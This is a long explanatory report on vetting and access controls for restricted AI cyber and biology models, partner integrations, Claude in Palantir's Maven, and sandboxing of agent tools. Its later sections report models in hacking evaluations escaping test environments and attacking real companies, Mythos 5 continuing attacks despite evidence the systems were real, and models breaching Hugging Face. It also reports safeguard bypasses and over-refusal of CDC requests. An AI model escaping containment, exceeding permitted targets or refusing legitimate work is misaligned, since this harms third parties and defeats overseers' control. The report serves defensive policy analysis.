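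After approval, an organisation usually still has to turn on access itself. In Anthropic's developer console, an administrator does this by assigning the tier to a workspace other than the default one. For the two higher tiers, every organisation administrator counts towards the user limit, and if the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number is back within it. Someone will quickly notice the lost access, but an unsuitable person within the limit is much harder to spot.

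Smaller customers on Anthropic's Team plan don't have this last step. Defense Access turns on for every user, so a 50-person company with one security engineer would loosen the cybersecurity safeguards for all 50. Such a company might do better to apply from a console account, where it can limit access to one workspace.

### What is an approval worth on another channel?

When Anthropic first put Mythos on a cloud platform, only organisations named in advance on an initial allow-list could use it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced in April that AWS staff would contact these organisations, and it offered no way for others to apply. AWS and Anthropic gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software.

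The Cyber Verification Program gave more organisations a way to apply, but it became available on different cloud platforms at different times. The July entries below come from Anthropic's instructions that month.

| Channel | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Open | Open, with the tiers depending on the plan |
| Microsoft Foundry | Open | All tiers |
| Google's Agent Platform | Closed | All tiers |
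| Amazon Bedrock | Closed | Only for organisations with a data retention exemption |

In August, Google Cloud told customers that it did not support the programme. Anthropic had added Google by October, so a security team still relying on Google's August page would have wrongly concluded that it had to switch cloud providers.

Anthropic normally requires that people be able to review automated safety flags, but Bedrock doesn't yet support this. Customers can therefore join through Bedrock only if Anthropic has exempted them from data retention, even if they are willing to have their text kept and reviewed. Anthropic plans to extend access through a system that lets eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

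Where the programme is available, a customer approved by Anthropic can link up to ten Google projects or AWS accounts to its verified identity, and it can add another account later without a new application. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must still turn on the tier for each project, accept Google's addendum and enable data sharing. Access to Mythos through the cloud platforms starts about five business days after approval. The approval doesn't extend to a company's other Anthropic organisations, and Anthropic counts a company's Claude account and its developer console account as separate organisations.

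OpenAI's approval to use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT does not cover use through the API, and Amazon Bedrock does not offer the model.

Anthropic's approach saves customers from proving the same facts repeatedly, but one mistaken approval could give access to the model on several clouds. The linking step proves that someone with administrator rights controls the cloud account, not that everyone with a login belongs to the team Anthropic vetted. Portable approval therefore makes the customer's own user list more important.

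### NTI's levels for biological tools

OpenAI and Anthropic have staff to run these checks. Many biological AI tools come from university groups without such staff, and some of those groups publish the complete model for anyone to download. Carter and Butchello wrote their January 2026 framework for NTI with such developers in mind, drawing on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop.

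The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk, and the checks depend on both the level and the kind of access. A user with the full model can remove its safeguards and share it without anyone knowing. A developer that hosts the model and offers it through an API can keep the safeguards in place and watch for unusual use, so the framework allows a lighter check.

| Risk level | Example | Who may get the full model | Who may use it through an API |
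|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

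Each criterion comes with suggested checks. A developer could establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate by automatically checking an email address or phone number and confirming an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To check that the user has a reason to use the model, it could also require a video call or an identity document and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. To check that the user has a specific project, it could examine grant documents, look for institutional oversight and contact a colleague who knows the plans.

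Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that make DNA to order, which already screen their customers. For risky orders, those companies often go further than the framework and ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. The framework's lighter check is reasonable because an AI tool supplies a design rather than physical material, though Carter and Butchello note that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

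Assigning the level is harder than checking the user. Under the framework, developers should consider how someone could misuse the tool, and consider a higher level if it learned from new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the field has no established best practice for this. A tool's level can also rise after release. For example, the makers of Evo 1 and Evo 2 showed that the models could design working viral genomes, and experimental validation of this kind is a reason for more caution under the framework. A developer that has already published a model's files by that point can't retrieve the copies.

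Cost is another obstacle. Registering users by email is cheap, but a small academic group with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even that for years, and the checks at levels 3 and 4 require continuing support. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that would host the tools and vet users. In a follow-up article the next month, Jaime Yassif wrote that NTI would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a demonstration platform. Until developers have such a platform, many will have to either run the checks themselves or release their work openly.

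### Outsiders who reached a restricted model

People outside the approved group used Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of members of a private online chat had gained access. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also benefited from information that had leaked earlier. They had reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks, but not for cyberattacks.

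Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor's environment. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems.

This happened through a company that worked for Anthropic, so better vetting of customers would probably not have prevented it. Contractors who test, label or support a model may be able to reach it without going through any of the four decisions that apply to customers. A developer needs to keep an equally careful list of these contractors and to separate their systems from the restricted model when their work doesn't require it.

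David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". Anthropic had given about 40 companies access, and Lindner estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random chat group could reach the model, China must already have done so. The incident shows that unauthorised access was possible, but it is not evidence that any particular government had gained access.

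The concern about numbers is more convincing, and Anthropic's later limits of 75 and 25 users partly address it. Customers in those tiers must also confirm that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and restrict outbound network connections. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer allow API keys, the password-like codes that software uses to identify itself. These measures should make stolen credentials less useful, but they do less to stop an authorised employee from misusing the model on an approved device.

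In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) objects more broadly that a company is not ready for a powerful cybersecurity model just because a vendor has admitted it. A bank might meet every entry requirement and still have no plan for who reviews the model's findings or which systems the model may access. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly accepted this point by making security controls a condition of access, but much of the proof is again the customer's own attestation. A large bank and a small charity can give the same attestation with very different systems in place, so a customer would be wise to begin its own checks once it is approved.

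### When the government decides

In June 2026 the US government overruled the developers' choices. Officials had received reports of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards (Forlini, 2026). The Commerce Department then barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026).

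Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality alone. An administrator who adds a colleague to a workspace normally needs to know that person's job but has no particular reason to record their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls that record citizenship.

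Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders, and DW reported that the government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Meanwhile, it had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 approved customers, none of which OpenAI had named.

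Officials still influenced access after those restrictions ended. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. By September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, companies were competing for "trusted partner" status under a government programme whose rules nobody outside the administration seemed to understand.

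A government can have intelligence about an applicant that developers lack, which is a good reason to consult it about the riskiest uses. The case for letting it choose customers without published criteria is much weaker. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* reports that Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding company by company, with no law, process or oversight. Applicants rejected from Anthropic's programme, by contrast, can at least read the requirements and reapply after seven days.

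### Small laboratories and foreign institutions

Vetting favours organisations that already have a record. For example, an in-house red team can support its application to Anthropic with an annual report, a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for a year. Large companies already have most of these. The Stack noted in April that many of the same organisations, including JPMorganChase and Nvidia, appeared in both Anthropic's restricted programme and the highest tier of OpenAI's.

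Carter and Butchello heard the same concern about biology, that legitimacy checks tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly those in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to assess unusual cases because an automated check might reject them. Another warned that some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could lead to lost funding or intimidation.

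Developers accept some smaller applicants. Anthropic accepts individuals for Defense Access and has a separate route to Red Team Access for small testing firms without an industry accreditation. These firms need at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent client work. OpenAI offers an academic plan for laboratories at US universities, and the head of each laboratory controls who has access. The plan doesn't include the API, and universities outside the US must seek an enterprise or business agreement instead.

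In mid-2026, OpenAI described an access scheme for selected institutions in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The company acknowledged that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but said it was prioritising safety where research could also cause harm. That is a fair reason for checking a small laboratory carefully, but it doesn't explain why the scheme was open only to institutions with service agreements. A contract gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, though a poorer laboratory may not be able to afford one.

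Established institutions aren't guaranteed access either. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported in September that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that routinely tests advanced models before release. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before sharing them with the institute. The institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Excluding an experienced tester seems particularly harmful because its findings could have informed decisions about who else should get access. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad.

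### Responders in the middle of an attack

Ordinary safeguards can hinder the victim of an attack, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's escaped models broke into its systems in July. To work out what had happened, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

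People drew different lessons from this. The company wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further. He told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious material during an attack, and that open models let them work without asking permission. His business depends on open models, though his staff's experience supports his point. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued against restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely, saying there was no reason to do so.

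Sacks's conclusion goes too far, because developers can verify responders without removing the safeguard for everyone. Diana Kelley of Noma Security made a similar argument in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, saying that no leading provider offered responders a verified way past the safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes for vetted defenders by then, so that was not quite right. But a company that applied during the attack might not have got access in time. In July, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days, and the attackers had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) responded to the incident by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and encouraging other defenders to apply. This helps a company in the next attack if it applies before the attack happens.

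Anthropic's Defense Access now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, but the target for a decision is still two days, and the programme's instructions include no faster route for an organisation already under attack. A developer could offer one by verifying a company in advance and loosening the safeguards only when a named security officer declares an emergency. Hugging Face advised companies to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that can run on their own machines, which also avoids sending the attacker's data and any stolen passwords outside the company.

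## What happens when a partner builds the model into its own product?

A company that is not approved to use a restricted model may still benefit from it by buying a partner's product that contains the model. The developer has vetted the partner but may know nothing about the partner's customers.

The partner also decides which requests reach the model and which answers its customers see. All its customers' requests usually arrive under one account. If the partner is a security company, that account will be full of questions about malware and software flaws, so a criminal customer's requests may not stand out.

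### OpenAI's opposite rules for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI doesn't let partners build GPT-Rosalind into products for outsiders. Under rules OpenAI updated around the start of November 2026, only an approved organisation's authorised staff may use the model, and only for internal work. The organisation may not offer it to others through a customer-facing product, API, agent or service. A drug company with API approval could connect GPT-Rosalind to the software its own chemists use, but it couldn't sell that software to other laboratories with the model built in.

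The rule is less clear about sharing results. A contract laboratory might have its approved staff use the model and then send a client the finished analysis. The client would have no access to the model, but work for a paying client may not count as internal use, so the laboratory should ask OpenAI first.

OpenAI has long treated its ordinary models differently. Its *Business Terms* (2023) let customers build the API into their own applications and offer those to end users. Its mid-2025 services agreement prohibited customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, so they could sell a product built on the API but not access to the API itself.

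In cybersecurity, OpenAI recruits partners to build on its restricted models. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reported in June 2026 that security companies in a new partner programme could use GPT-5.5, with special access for cybersecurity, in their products and services. Their customers would benefit from the model, but only the partners would have direct access to it. In August, OpenAI opened both Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red to partners. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported that the programme included 16 major cybersecurity vendors. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced more than 35 partner products and services in September. By then, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

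OpenAI hasn't explained why the two rules differ. One plausible reason is that a security product can often help customers without giving them the most dangerous output. Customers mainly want their software repaired, and a repair is usually less useful to an attacker than a working exploit. In biology, customers often need the explanation or design itself, which is just as useful to someone with bad intentions. A security company can also check whether a customer controls a server, but there is no similar ownership check to establish whether a question about a protein is legitimate.

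But the ban rules out narrow biology products that might be safer than the chat window that approved laboratories already have. For example, a partner could build a tool that accepts a list of candidate drugs and returns only a ranking, which would give its users much less freedom than a researcher with direct access has.

Resale is a third arrangement, in which another company sells access to the developer's service without necessarily building anything around it. As of July 2025, Anthropic's terms for government orders placed through the reseller Carahsoft still required customers and their users to follow Anthropic's Usage Policy.

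### How the Daybreak partner programme works

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* sets out four stages, as of early December 2026. A company first applies with an interest form. If its planned use looks suitable, OpenAI contacts it to discuss the details. The two companies then build and test the product and its safeguards together, and finally the partner launches it. Applying doesn't guarantee a place, access to a model or a launch date.

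Partners can offer two kinds of service. In a product integration, the model performs a limited task inside software the customer already uses. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and give the customer the results. Product integrations are cheaper to offer to many customers, while managed services put a person between the customer and the model.

| Partner | What the model does | What the customer gets |
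|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Assesses risks in the customer's cloud systems | Guidance on fixing them |
| Cloudflare | Helps identify which flaws matter most, using live traffic | Proposed patches and temporary protections |
| Sophos | Checks whether a possible route of attack works | A verdict with evidence, and repairs reviewed by an analyst |
| SentinelOne | Helps experts examine code, malware and signs of a break-in | An expert-led service |
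| Zscaler | Reconstructs how an attack could unfold | Repairs that need human approval |
| Cisco | Scans add-ons for AI agents for hidden threats | Findings with evidence; Cisco is still validating the models for this use |

OpenAI's conditions leave partners considerable discretion. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight as safeguards that an engagement "can include", depending on the work. A hospital buying one of these products can't assume the product has all five.

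The firmest condition bars the partner from transferring access to the underlying model. The partner can't hand over its credentials, but it may still be able to add a text box to its product. If the box forwards whatever a customer types and displays whatever the model returns, the customer has close to direct access. Whether a product is really narrow therefore depends on its design, which OpenAI can examine during the build stage.

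### Which controls can a partner add?

The simplest control is to replace free text with a fixed task. A Sophos customer who wants to know whether a weakness is exploitable doesn't need to write instructions for the model, because the product already defines the question. This means the customer can't keep rewording a refused request until it works. However, the customer may still choose what the model examines. A product that analyses any code its customers upload could find flaws in a program that a customer has stolen or plans to attack.

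Partners can also limit the output. OpenAI describes product integrations as returning "curated outputs", and Cisco's scanners are meant to report findings rather than open a session with the model. A partner could test an attack on its own systems and tell the customer only that the attack works. But security teams reasonably want evidence, since models make mistakes, and evidence looks more like instructions for the attack as it becomes more complete. OpenAI's description of the programme doesn't specify how much detail a partner may return.

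Before testing a system, a partner should establish that the customer owns it or has permission to test it. OpenAI expects partners to agree the boundaries of each engagement with the customer, but a dishonest customer could include a competitor's server. OpenAI's public account of the programme doesn't describe a specific ownership check. Some products provide good evidence of ownership anyway. A company normally has to route its website through Cloudflare before Cloudflare can analyse the traffic, and an outsider would struggle to reroute someone else's website. A consultancy that tests systems over the internet has no such evidence unless it asks for it. Anthropic makes customers prove control of a cloud account, which shows that such checks are practical, although controlling an account doesn't prove authority over every system a team might test.

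Per-customer identifiers let the developer tell a partner's customers apart. The partner attaches a stable code to each customer's requests. If a run of suspicious requests carries the same code, the developer can ask the partner to investigate that customer without learning the names of all the others. The profile links in Anthropic's October programme go further because they lead to an identity that Anthropic itself has verified. OpenAI lists identity verification as a possible safeguard for Daybreak partners but doesn't say whether the partner passes any of that information on.

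Human approval is the easiest control to find in the Daybreak products. Proofpoint's system recommends next steps that people control, Tenable combines the model's work with review by researchers, and Sophos and Zscaler put a person in charge of repairs. OpenAI mentions no approval step for Abnormal, whose product investigates and responds to suspicious accounts "at machine speed". Speed helps during an attack, but a mistaken response could lock out a hospital's staff before anyone reviews it.

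Most of these approvals come after the model has done its analysis. They can stop a harmful repair, but they aren't designed to identify requests the customer should never have made. A managed service is stronger here because the partner's staff can question a request before giving it to the model.

### Claude inside Maven

A legal dispute in 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence of what a developer can see when its model is supplied through a partner. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplies the Pentagon with the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence to help military staff identify and prioritise targets. According to Scientific American, Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to "secret". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the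 Northern District of California, records that the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through partners' platforms since March 2025.

Several outlets reported that Maven used Claude but gave only a rough picture of its role. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cited two people who said in March 2026 that many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's technology. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) said that Maven used Claude to analyse the data it had gathered. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relayed a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets during the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

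These reports don't establish which of those steps Claude performed. Maven also contains image-recognition software that identifies vehicles and equipment. Večernji list's *Pentagon razvija novi sustav koji bi mogao promijeniti način vođenja ratova*, summarising a Wired article, noted in March that neither Palantir nor Anthropic had explained Claude's military use in detail.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Amodei could apply the policy to that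 kind of use, but he evidently couldn't check what had happened in this case.

According to the August court order, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic also couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was in use. To change the model's behaviour, it had to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before approving.

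Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that these limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. A commenter in *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already argued that a policy could not guarantee proper use on hardware Anthropic didn't control and couldn't inspect.

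In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told an appeals court it had no "kill switch" for Claude. Anthropic had an incentive to stress how little control it had, because the government had labelled it a supply chain risk, partly on the grounds that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this and later retreated from the claim, so Anthropic's account is fairly reliable on this point.

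Anthropic could not see the traffic, so it had to learn about problems from other people. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic heard about the refusals and worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Relying on reports worked in this case because customers who want an answer have a good reason to complain when the model refuses, but they have no such reason when it gives them a forbidden answer.

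An Anthropic executive asked a company that supplied software to the Pentagon about the use of Claude in one military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the record doesn't show whether the executive's concern was about reliability, legality or something else. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection to the use, but the Pentagon still cited the question as a reason for treating Anthropic as a risk. Other developers may now hesitate to ask a partner how a government customer is using their models.

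### What Palantir and officials say about Minab

Accounts of the school strike mostly concern Maven as a whole rather than Claude. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials described bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. A military database still listed the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users had expected the system to flag old or contradictory records, although it was unclear why.

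Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government kept primary responsibility for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The new features show that Palantir was able to add a safeguard that some users had wrongly assumed was already there, though they don't prove that the old product was defective.

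Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, also says in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that humans retained the final authority over what to attack and when. The article adds that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The Pentagon's full findings might settle more of this, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay releasing them.

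Human approval is a much weaker control when people have little time to check the output. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, but that one person could now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If that person also had to check every target, they would have about 14 seconds for each. Other people may review the targets later, but they would need time and independent information to catch an error like the one at Minab.

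Sankar also said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, without any effect on operations, and was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models. Palantir has a commercial interest in showing that models are easy to swap, and in March one of Reuters' sources expected the company to have to rebuild parts of its software. If Sankar is right, the people who build applications in Palantir's software choose which model each application uses, so a model developer's refusal training protects an application only until someone selects a different model.

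### Is a narrow product safer than direct access?

Anthropic's argument for embedding Mythos 5 is that users pose the most risk when they can steer the model themselves. This is convincing for a product that performs only one task, because an attacker who steals a login can't redirect the model to another task. The partner may also know which machines the customer runs and what the customer normally asks for, which the model's developer would find hard to learn from the text of a request.

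The opposing argument is that embedding hides users from the developer, which is best able to recognise misuse because it sees traffic from many partners and knows how people have abused its models before. If someone divided an attack among three security products, each partner might see an ordinary customer, and only the developer would receive every part of the attack. It could connect the parts only if all three partners identified the customer in the same way, so a separate code from each partner wouldn't be enough. A link to one verified identity, like Anthropic's, could solve this if all three products supported it.

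But the developer isn't always the best judge, because it may recognise an unusual technique without knowing whether the customer owns the system under test. The partner may know who owns the system but not recognise the technique. The two companies therefore have good reason to share information, though this doesn't justify giving every customer direct access.

Maven is weak evidence against narrow products, because it is a broad platform on which users can build their own applications. The reported failures at Minab also involved authorised staff trusting an old record. Even if Anthropic could have read every prompt, it might have seen only a site that the military's database labelled as a base.

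The case is stronger evidence that a developer needs some information from its partners, though not necessarily full transcripts. Claude Gov already produced risk scores, so the Pentagon could in principle have sent Anthropic a periodic count of high-risk prompts without revealing their text. The Pentagon might still have refused, since even a count could reveal when an operation was under way. A commercial security company would have much less reason to withhold such figures, and a developer could require them before the product launches.

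## What may the model connect to, and who enforces the limits?

A model that only answers questions can do harm only if somebody acts on the answer. Once a company connects it to other systems, the model can run code, change a database record, start a laboratory instrument or order DNA. The damage from a mistake depends largely on which systems the model can reach and what it is allowed to do there.

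To use a connection, the model writes a request, such as a search for a particular protein sequence, and ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result as text. Whoever runs that software, usually the customer or a partner, can enforce limits whatever request the model writes. But developers and cloud platforms also host some tools, such as web search, on their own machines, and a customer's firewall doesn't control traffic from those machines.

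### The route in and the routes out

Connections to the model and connections from it need separate protection. For incoming connections, cloud platforms typically offer private endpoints, addresses that can be reached only from the customer's own cloud network. The customer can also choose the region where the model runs and restrict who holds the keys to the account. These settings make it harder for outsiders to read the traffic or use the account.

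Private endpoints and in-country hosting don't limit the model's tools. A hospital could send every prompt through a private endpoint to a model in its own country, then give its assistant a search tool that sends a patient's details to a foreign company in a query. The details would leave the country even though the private endpoint worked as intended.

### Models under test that reached real systems

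In 2026, several developers found that test environments can easily be left connected to outside systems. They were testing models' hacking skills, often by having a model retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. In some runs, the models attacked real organisations instead.

| Who built the environment | Whose models | Internet access | What the models reached |
|---|---|---|---|
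| Irregular, a testing company | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Open by mistake | Systems at several real companies |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Closed, except for an internal service that supplied software packages | OpenAI's research systems, parts of Hugging Face and some other services |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Several, including Claude Mythos 5 | Open on purpose | Real people and organisations |

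Anthropic's prompts told its models they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines had it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, which SecurityWeek also traced to an environment built by Irregular.

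Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. A person familiar with the matter said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta blamed an error by its testing partner (Reuters, 2026, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*).

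Irregular had also chosen a fictional company name that matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network. In most runs the model stayed inside that network, but in a handful it targeted the real site. Anthropic's prompts set no limit on where the model could look.

Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Anthropic's account is more detailed and is based on the individual transcripts, so it probably shows better how widespread the problem was.

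Irregular configured the environment, but Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have tested every path to the internet beforehand, watched the runs live or read the logs more thoroughly. A customer and a partner can easily make the same mistake if each assumes that the other has blocked internet access.

OpenAI's failure was different because the company had built and restricted the environment itself. OpenAI said that the models had no direct internet access and could only install software through the internal package service. But that service could reach the internet, and the models found unknown flaws that let them get online through it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a security incident in early July did not grasp the wider problem. They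 rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the models were online again.

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. It ran one exercise 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The exercises and models differed, so comparing these rates doesn't measure the effect of internet access, but AISI's result shows that the rate can be far from negligible.

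### What the testers changed

Irregular disabled the affected test and said it would document each set-up with its customers, recheck fictional names before every run and review more of the models' actions by hand. It still argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers have internet access. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details of its fixes, and The Record found Irregular's disclosure less complete than AISI's.

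Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under stricter rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, asks testers to do the following:

- Run the model in an isolated environment that can reach only the model's own API, and keep the API keys outside it.
- Verify those settings before every test, after having the model look for ways out under close supervision.
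- Check that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another route.
- State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt.
- Monitor the run live and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Anthropic now recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", because the second statement, if wrong, gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents largely to this misunderstanding. In September, it judged the models more harshly, finding that they had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It also found that Mythos 5 kept attacking in reruns that made this clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

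OpenAI is moving risky work into more isolated environments. It has also built network controls so that compromising one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that these were all tests rather than customer deployments. Cybersecurity tests encourage the model to persist, and testers run them many thousands of times. Testers also switch off safeguards that most customers have. But some of the same safeguards are switched off for vetted customers using Mythos 5, so a security team using it is closer to the test conditions than an ordinary Fable 5 user is. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing its containment advice for partners with Mythos 5.

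### Who sets the controls on a cloud platform?

A cloud platform usually supplies the controls for restricting a model, and the customer decides how to use them. If a partner builds the application, the partner may take over many of the responsibilities listed in the customer's column below.

| Control | What the platform usually supplies | What the customer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Private route to the model | Private endpoints and a choice of regions | Whether to use them and block the public route |
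| Isolated execution | Virtual machines or a hosted code tool | Which files go in and when to wipe the machine |
| Permitted destinations | Firewalls and network rules | Which addresses the software can reach |
| Temporary credentials | An identity service that issues them | What each one allows and how soon it expires |
| Human approval | Sometimes an approval step in its agent service | Which actions need approval, and from whom |
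| Untrusted text | Sometimes a filter | Which tools the model keeps after reading it |

The model's developer isn't in the table because the developer normally can't see or set the customer's network rules. Alex Goller of Illumio, whom Poireault interviewed, recommends that customers monitor what an agent is doing and divide their networks so that one failure can't spread.

**Isolated execution.** A sandbox is a separate virtual computer where the model's code runs. It should contain only the files the task needs, and the customer should wipe it afterwards. If the university biochemist's assistant runs faulty analysis code in a sandbox, the code may ruin the copy of her data there but shouldn't change the original. When the platform hosts the code tool, it also runs the sandbox, so the customer has to ask what the tool can reach.

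**Permitted destinations.** The safest starting point is to block all outgoing traffic, then allow only the addresses the task needs. Each allowed service also gives the model access to whatever that service can reach. Allowing OpenAI's package service was reasonable, since code often needs extra software, but it gave access to the whole internet. A customer could instead install the packages in advance or use a store of approved packages that has no outside connection.

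**Temporary credentials.** Software needs a credential to open a database, and anyone who obtains that credential can use it too. They can do far less damage with one that only allows reading a single folder for an hour than with an administrator's permanent key. Anthropic's rule about keeping keys outside the sandbox adds further protection. A small program there can attach the key to each approved request, so the model's code uses the connection without seeing the key.

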